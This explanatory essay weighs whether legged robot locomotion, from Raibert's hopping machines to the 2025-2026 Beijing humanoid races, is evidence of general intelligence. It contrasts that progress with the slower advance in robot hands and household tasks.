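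Machines solved a version of this problem long before they could walk. Raibert (1986) recounts in *Legged Robots* that in 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a small truck from toy construction set parts that could balance a pole. Two switches at the base of the pole detected which way it was tipping, and the truck drove in that direction. To reach a destination, the truck first had to drive away from it so that the pole would tip the right way. This first move follows from the physics of the pole, though someone watching might have called it planning.

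### Where to put the foot

Most walking machines of the 1970s always kept their centre of mass above their feet and moved very slowly. Marc Raibert wanted machines that tipped and caught themselves, as animals do. He started with one that hopped like a kangaroo on a single springy leg, because it had to balance but didn't have to coordinate several legs.

Raibert split the problem into three parts and was surprised that simple rules worked for each. One rule controlled how hard the leg pushed off, and therefore how high the machine hopped. Another turned the hip to keep the body level while the foot was on the ground. The last controlled speed, by choosing where the foot would land. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, write it as

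$$x_f = \frac{\dot{x}\,T_s}{2} + k\,(\dot{x} - \dot{x}_d)$$

x_f is how far ahead of the centre of mass to put the foot. ẋ is the current speed, ẋ_d is the desired speed, T_s is how long the foot will stay on the ground, and k is a setting that determines how strongly the machine corrects its speed.

Suppose the machine travels at the desired speed of 1 metre per second and each contact with the ground lasts 0.2 seconds. The body moves 0.2 metres during the contact, and the rule puts the foot in the middle of that distance, 0.1 metres ahead. The body slows a little while it is behind the foot and speeds up by the same amount once it has passed the foot, so its speed doesn't change overall.

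Suppose somebody pushes the machine from behind, and its speed rises to 1.4 metres per second. The middle of the distance is now 0.14 metres ahead. If k is 0.1 seconds, the second term adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 metres, so the foot lands 0.18 metres ahead. This calculation requires no information about who pushed the machine or why. The body then spends more of the contact behind the foot than in front of it, which slows the machine down.

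With some bookkeeping, the same rules worked for more legs. A running biped has only one foot on the ground at a time, so the computer could treat it as a hopper that keeps changing legs. A trotting four-legged machine moves its legs in pairs, and each pair can act as one leg. By 1986 the team had a biped that did flips, although a mechanical restraint stopped it from falling sideways and its computer and power supply were off the machine. The laboratory computer, a VAX-11/780, ran about a million instructions per second. In the hardware forecast, Moravec thought a computer would need to be a thousand times faster than that to match the retina.

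### Practice in simulation

Raibert's team wrote its rules by hand. Most newer running robots learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. A network receives measurements such as joint angles and body tilt, and outputs a target position for each joint. Training rewards the network for moving the robot as instructed and penalises it for wasting energy or falling.

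A simulator is never exactly right, and a network trained in one can come to depend on its errors. If the simulated floor always has the same friction, the network may learn a gait that works only on that floor. Developers therefore vary physical properties, such as friction and body weight, from one practice run to the next. Gaits that depend on one exact value then fail often enough that training replaces them with a gait that works across the whole range. If the real robot's properties and surroundings are within that range, the gait should work on it too.

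Hwangbo and colleagues made this approach widely known in 2019 with *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained a network to control a simulated version of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and using data from the real motors to make the simulated ones more accurate. The real robot then ran about 25% faster than its previous record and could get up after a fall. Two years later, a two-legged robot, Cassie, ran five kilometres outdoors. Jonathan Hurst, one of its creators, believes it was the first biped to use reinforcement learning to control its running outdoors.

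Each of these networks learned a few gaits. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained whole-body controllers to copy recordings of human movement. *SONIC* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes one trained on 700 hours of these recordings. It improved steadily with more data and compute, and it could follow movements outside its training data. *MimicAll* (2026) reports a single network that controls many different humanoid bodies in simulation. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, moved their networks from the simulator to a real robot without further training, and the robot kept its balance when people pushed it.

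Recent controllers still use much of the old physics. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) calculates each foothold with a version of Raibert's rule and uses a network to adjust the result. *HULK* (2026), which concerns humanoids that push and carry things, uses the distance between the capture point and the area under the feet. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a reward for keeping the centre of mass close to the point where the feet push. Its training also requires less exact copying of movements that are likely to make the robot fall. Caron instead had a network learn its own version of the capture point from an hour of data from a real two-legged robot on wheels. The robot then followed planned movements more accurately than with the textbook formula.

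Robot controllers have broadened from one gait to almost any recorded movement, much as AI moved from separate game-playing networks to GPT-3. But these controllers need a movement to copy, so a person or another program still has to decide that the robot should climb the stairs, or notice that a child is sitting on them. In a demonstration in *SONIC*, a model that takes in images and language directs the controller. Most of what we would call intelligence in that combined system has to come from the model directing it.

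People also learn new kinds of balance very quickly. In the 1960s, engineers at General Electric put volunteers on top of a jointed machine about six metres tall that copied the movements of their ankles and hips. Raibert reports that all 86 learned to balance it in under 15 minutes, most of them in two or three. It wouldn't be fair to compare them with an untrained network, because they had been balancing their own bodies for decades and a tall machine tips slowly. But the result does show what efficient learning looks like in this field, and researchers could run the same kind of test on a controller that has already practised for hundreds of simulated hours.

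### The races in Beijing

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. One robot fell at the starting line and another lost its head, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). Bloomberg counted four finishers among 21 robots. The news agency UNB (2026) later reported that six of 20 teams completed the course.

A year later, more than 100 teams entered, and the winner beat the human world record by almost seven minutes. In August 2026, robots also beat human running records at the World Humanoid Robot Games, again in Beijing. One model, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, and finally 8.64.

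| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |
| 100 metres | 21.5 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |

The half-marathon figures are for the official winners. The improvement is remarkable, but fast running is not very new. Raibert's biped reached 5.9 metres per second in 1988, and the half-marathon winner averaged about 7. The newer robot also carried its own power, kept itself from falling sideways, and ran 21 kilometres instead of a few laps of a laboratory. Those are large advances, mostly in motors, cooling and reliability.

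The organizers said that 38% of the half-marathon entries ran autonomously and people controlled the rest remotely. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy. A remote-controlled robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026), but the rule raised its time to about 58 minutes. That adjustment gave the win to a robot that navigated by itself, a model called Lightning from the phone maker Honor.

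The autonomous robots also relied on people. They ran on a course that their teams had rehearsed, with support crews behind them, and when Lightning crashed into a barricade, it stayed down until its handlers stood it up. At the August games, more than 40% of the events required autonomy. After the 100-metre final, several runners, including the champion, hit a padded barrier beyond the finish line. The Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) describes staff spraying fire extinguishers at the robots on the ground.

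Tien Kung Omni, a smaller robot, won its class of the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds with its hands raised near its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), the engineer Han Gang says that the team had designed a human-style arm swing. Training with rewards in simulation gradually replaced it with the raised hands. This posture reduces the load on the shoulder motors, which can overheat before the robot has run 400 metres if it swings its arms fast.

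A made-up example shows how this can happen without any insight by the robot. Suppose the reward is a score for speed minus a penalty for motor load. A gait with swinging arms scores 10 for speed and loses 4 for load, which leaves 6. A gait with raised hands scores 9 and loses only 1, which leaves 8. If random variation during practice produces slightly raised hands, training makes them more likely, and later variation can raise them further. Nobody programmed the posture, so it is fair to call it a discovery, but the process that found it could only find better ways to run.

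### What roboticists made of the races

Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who helped build Cassie, saw no scientific advance in how the robots ran. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), he credits the improvement over 2025 to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". The robots that steered themselves were autonomous for that task, as a lane-keeping car is for its own. Fern calls this specialized autonomy. It would have been more interesting scientifically to test whether a robot could get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

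Brooks was harsher and called the race a publicity stunt. His main objection was that people confuse performance with competence. If we hear that a stranger has run a half-marathon, we can infer that they have good balance, eyesight and resilience, because these abilities go together in people. We would also expect the stranger to manage on another course or in a crowd. We can't safely infer any of this about a robot that ran on a mapped course with a crew behind it.

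The changes that made the sprinting robots faster over 100 metres made them worse at almost everything else a humanoid is for. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for an investment fund, said in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that engineers had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles to save weight. The winners couldn't stop without crashing, and they couldn't have run in the relay because they had no hands to hold the baton.

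Other roboticists were more impressed. Dennis Hong of the University of California, Los Angeles, told ABC News in *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the sprint was a significant milestone, because balance, impacts and motor performance become much harder to manage at high speed. Hurst, who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, thinks that robotics has reached the scale at which the hard work can begin, and that complaining about what the runners can't do is like complaining that the first cars couldn't fly. This is a reasonable defence of the engineering, but it gives less support to the view that the races are a sign of general intelligence. Hurst himself measures progress by whether humanoids can work autonomously for hours in factories and warehouses.

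### Whether movement is the hard part

The best argument that walking robots matter for general intelligence starts from an observation Moravec published in 1988. It was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and feels difficult because we are not yet good at it.

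Brooks built a research programme on a similar idea. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. He concluded from these dates that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and survive in them. On this view, getting a robot to master movement is most of the work of building general intelligence.

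Events since then support part of this. A mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably do a household's laundry, which is the order we would expect from the paradox. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is a doubtful measure of its difficulty. Abstract thought may have come late because few animals had any use for it, or because it is hard. Eyes evolved many times in separate groups of animals, and flight at least four times, while human language seems to have appeared only once.

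Even if Brooks and Moravec were right about evolution, "movement" covers very different skills. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says people wrongly assume that running a half-marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry, because it is harder for them. If we take Moravec's paradox seriously, we should be less impressed by feats that exhaust a person and more impressed by things a small child does without thinking, such as finding a toy under a blanket. We should therefore learn more from a robot in an untidy kitchen than from one on a running track.

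A separate argument is that balance helps a robot learn, because a robot that can climb stairs and cross rough ground can go where people go, try things, and see what happens. As Brooks recalls, Alan Turing suggested in 1948 that a machine might need to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. This argument seems right but limited, since wheels are enough for most floors, and even excellent balance won't help a robot learn from roaming unless it can also retain what it learns.

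### Walking without thinking

In the late 1980s, the engineer Tad McGeer showed that a pair of mechanical legs with no motor or computer could walk stably down a gentle slope, powered by gravity. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, lands, and carries the body over while the other swings. If a step is slightly too long or too short, the shape and weight of the legs can make the next one closer to normal. Brooks mentions such walkers to argue that the mechanics of the human body, including its springy tendons, produce much of the motion of walking without active control.

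These machines can't walk on level ground, stop, turn, or cope with a hard push, so they don't do what the Beijing robots do. But they show that a steady, natural-looking walk requires no intelligence. Raibert and colleagues found something similar for running. They simulated a hopper made only of weights, springs and linkages, and it ran without motors if they started it the right way. A real version would need some control and energy.

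Animals provide another kind of evidence. For more than a century, physiologists have cut through the brains or spinal cords of cats to find out which parts a cat needs to walk.

| Where the cut is | What the cat can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Through the midbrain, which disconnects the forebrain | Walk on a treadmill when researchers stimulate a spot in the midbrain; trot and gallop when they increase the current | Set off without stimulation, or walk toward anything |
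| Slightly further forward, which leaves a little more of the brain connected | Start walking without stimulation | Steer toward a goal, or reliably avoid obstacles |
| Through the spinal cord, behind the front legs | Step with its hind legs on a treadmill after recovery and training, and match the speed of the belt | Control the hind legs voluntarily, or keep its hindquarters from toppling sideways |

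The Soviet physiologists Shik, Severin and Orlovsky reported the first of these results in 1966. The forebrain includes the cortex, which mammals need for much of what we call thinking. So walking rhythm, and even the change from a walk to a gallop, doesn't depend on thought.

The treadmill experiments show that a cat can have the machinery for walking and lack nearly everything else that makes a cat capable. Finding food, choosing a route and avoiding a dog all require parts of the brain that these cats can no longer use. But the experiments tested stepping, which is only part of balance. A frame usually held the cat's head and helped to support its body, and cats with a cut spinal cord need someone to steady them, so the experiments don't show that cats balance perfectly well without a forebrain. Nor do they show that stepping is simple, since the midbrain and spinal cord are complicated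 products of the same long evolution that impressed Brooks.

The downhill walkers, Raibert's hopper and the cats make it likely that engineers could build a good running robot without getting any closer to general intelligence, so such a robot should not change anyone's mind much. A walking robot would be excellent evidence of general intelligence if walking required it, as people once thought chess did.

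### From legs to hands

In his essay on robot hands, Brooks argued that training on video, Tesla and Figure's chosen method, would not give humanoids dexterity, however well they walked. To show how much hands depend on touch, he described an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

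A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Engineers have long been able to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have nothing comparable for touch, so developers can't collect touch data on the scale of internet text. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing, because reinforcement learning usually produces a rule that turns the latest measurements into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

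Walking is easier than handling objects on each of these points. Most of the information a robot needs to stay upright is in a few numbers, such as tilt, speed and foot position. A simulator can reproduce stiff legs on firm ground quite well, and failure is obvious. A robot's hands touch thousands of objects that bend, slip and tear, and a simulator has to get the friction and softness of each one roughly right. So success with the legs gives limited reason to expect the same training to work for the hands.

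One reader of the essay pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she couldn't do the factory and nursing jobs that companies have promised humanoids will do. Another reader noted that losing a sense is different from learning without it. The woman with numb fingertips had relied on touch all her life, but a robot could learn from the start to use other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks didn't object to adding other sensors, and argued only that ordinary video would not be enough.

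A third reader compared the argument to older doubts about language models. Sceptics were largely wrong to claim that machines could never master language from text alone because they had never seen or felt the things words refer to. Video of hands may also contain more than it seems to. A person's fingers visibly tighten when a glass starts to slip, so a network might learn something about slipping without feeling it. The same reader conceded that nobody has an internet's worth of such data, and that mistakes with a knife matter more than those in a paragraph.

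This comparison is a good reason to doubt confident claims that video can never be enough, but it gives little reason to expect that it will be. Brooks's conclusion is narrower than his title, since he praises university experiments that record touch along with movement. One group at MIT attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person can move the robot's fingers and feel some resistance from its joints.

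Brooks also sees a safety problem with how humanoids walk. Today's humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, and when one falls, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and the energy in its movements grows at least as fast. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A robot that balances well almost all the time could still be too dangerous for a home. Hurst's company is working on the problem too, and has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse.

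### Unfamiliar homes

Robots have made some progress with chores in places they have never been. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket, for example. With training data from about 100 different places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there. The chores were similar to ones it had practised, so the test mainly showed that it could do them in new rooms. This is still better evidence of general ability than a race, because the developers couldn't map the rooms in advance. The robots had two arms and rolled on wheels, so their success did not depend on balancing.

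The field looks similar in 2026. The August games included housework, hotel service and emergency response, but the superhuman results came in races and jumps. During the games, China's official newspaper, *People's Daily*, wrote that housekeeping and caregiving robots were "still in the pilot and validation phase". Walter says that "specialization is easy, general purpose is not." He thinks that locomotion is mostly solved but that robots still lack a strong, dexterous hand.

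Forecasts for the next stage differ widely. In August 2026 the founder of Unitree, a large Chinese maker of humanoids, said that they might have their "ChatGPT moment" in two or three years, and described a robot that could enter an unfamiliar place, such as a home, and complete tasks there. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both men sell robots, so neither forecast is disinterested. Robots that could do most of the chores in houses they had never entered would be strong evidence against Brooks's forecast, while further running records would be almost irrelevant.
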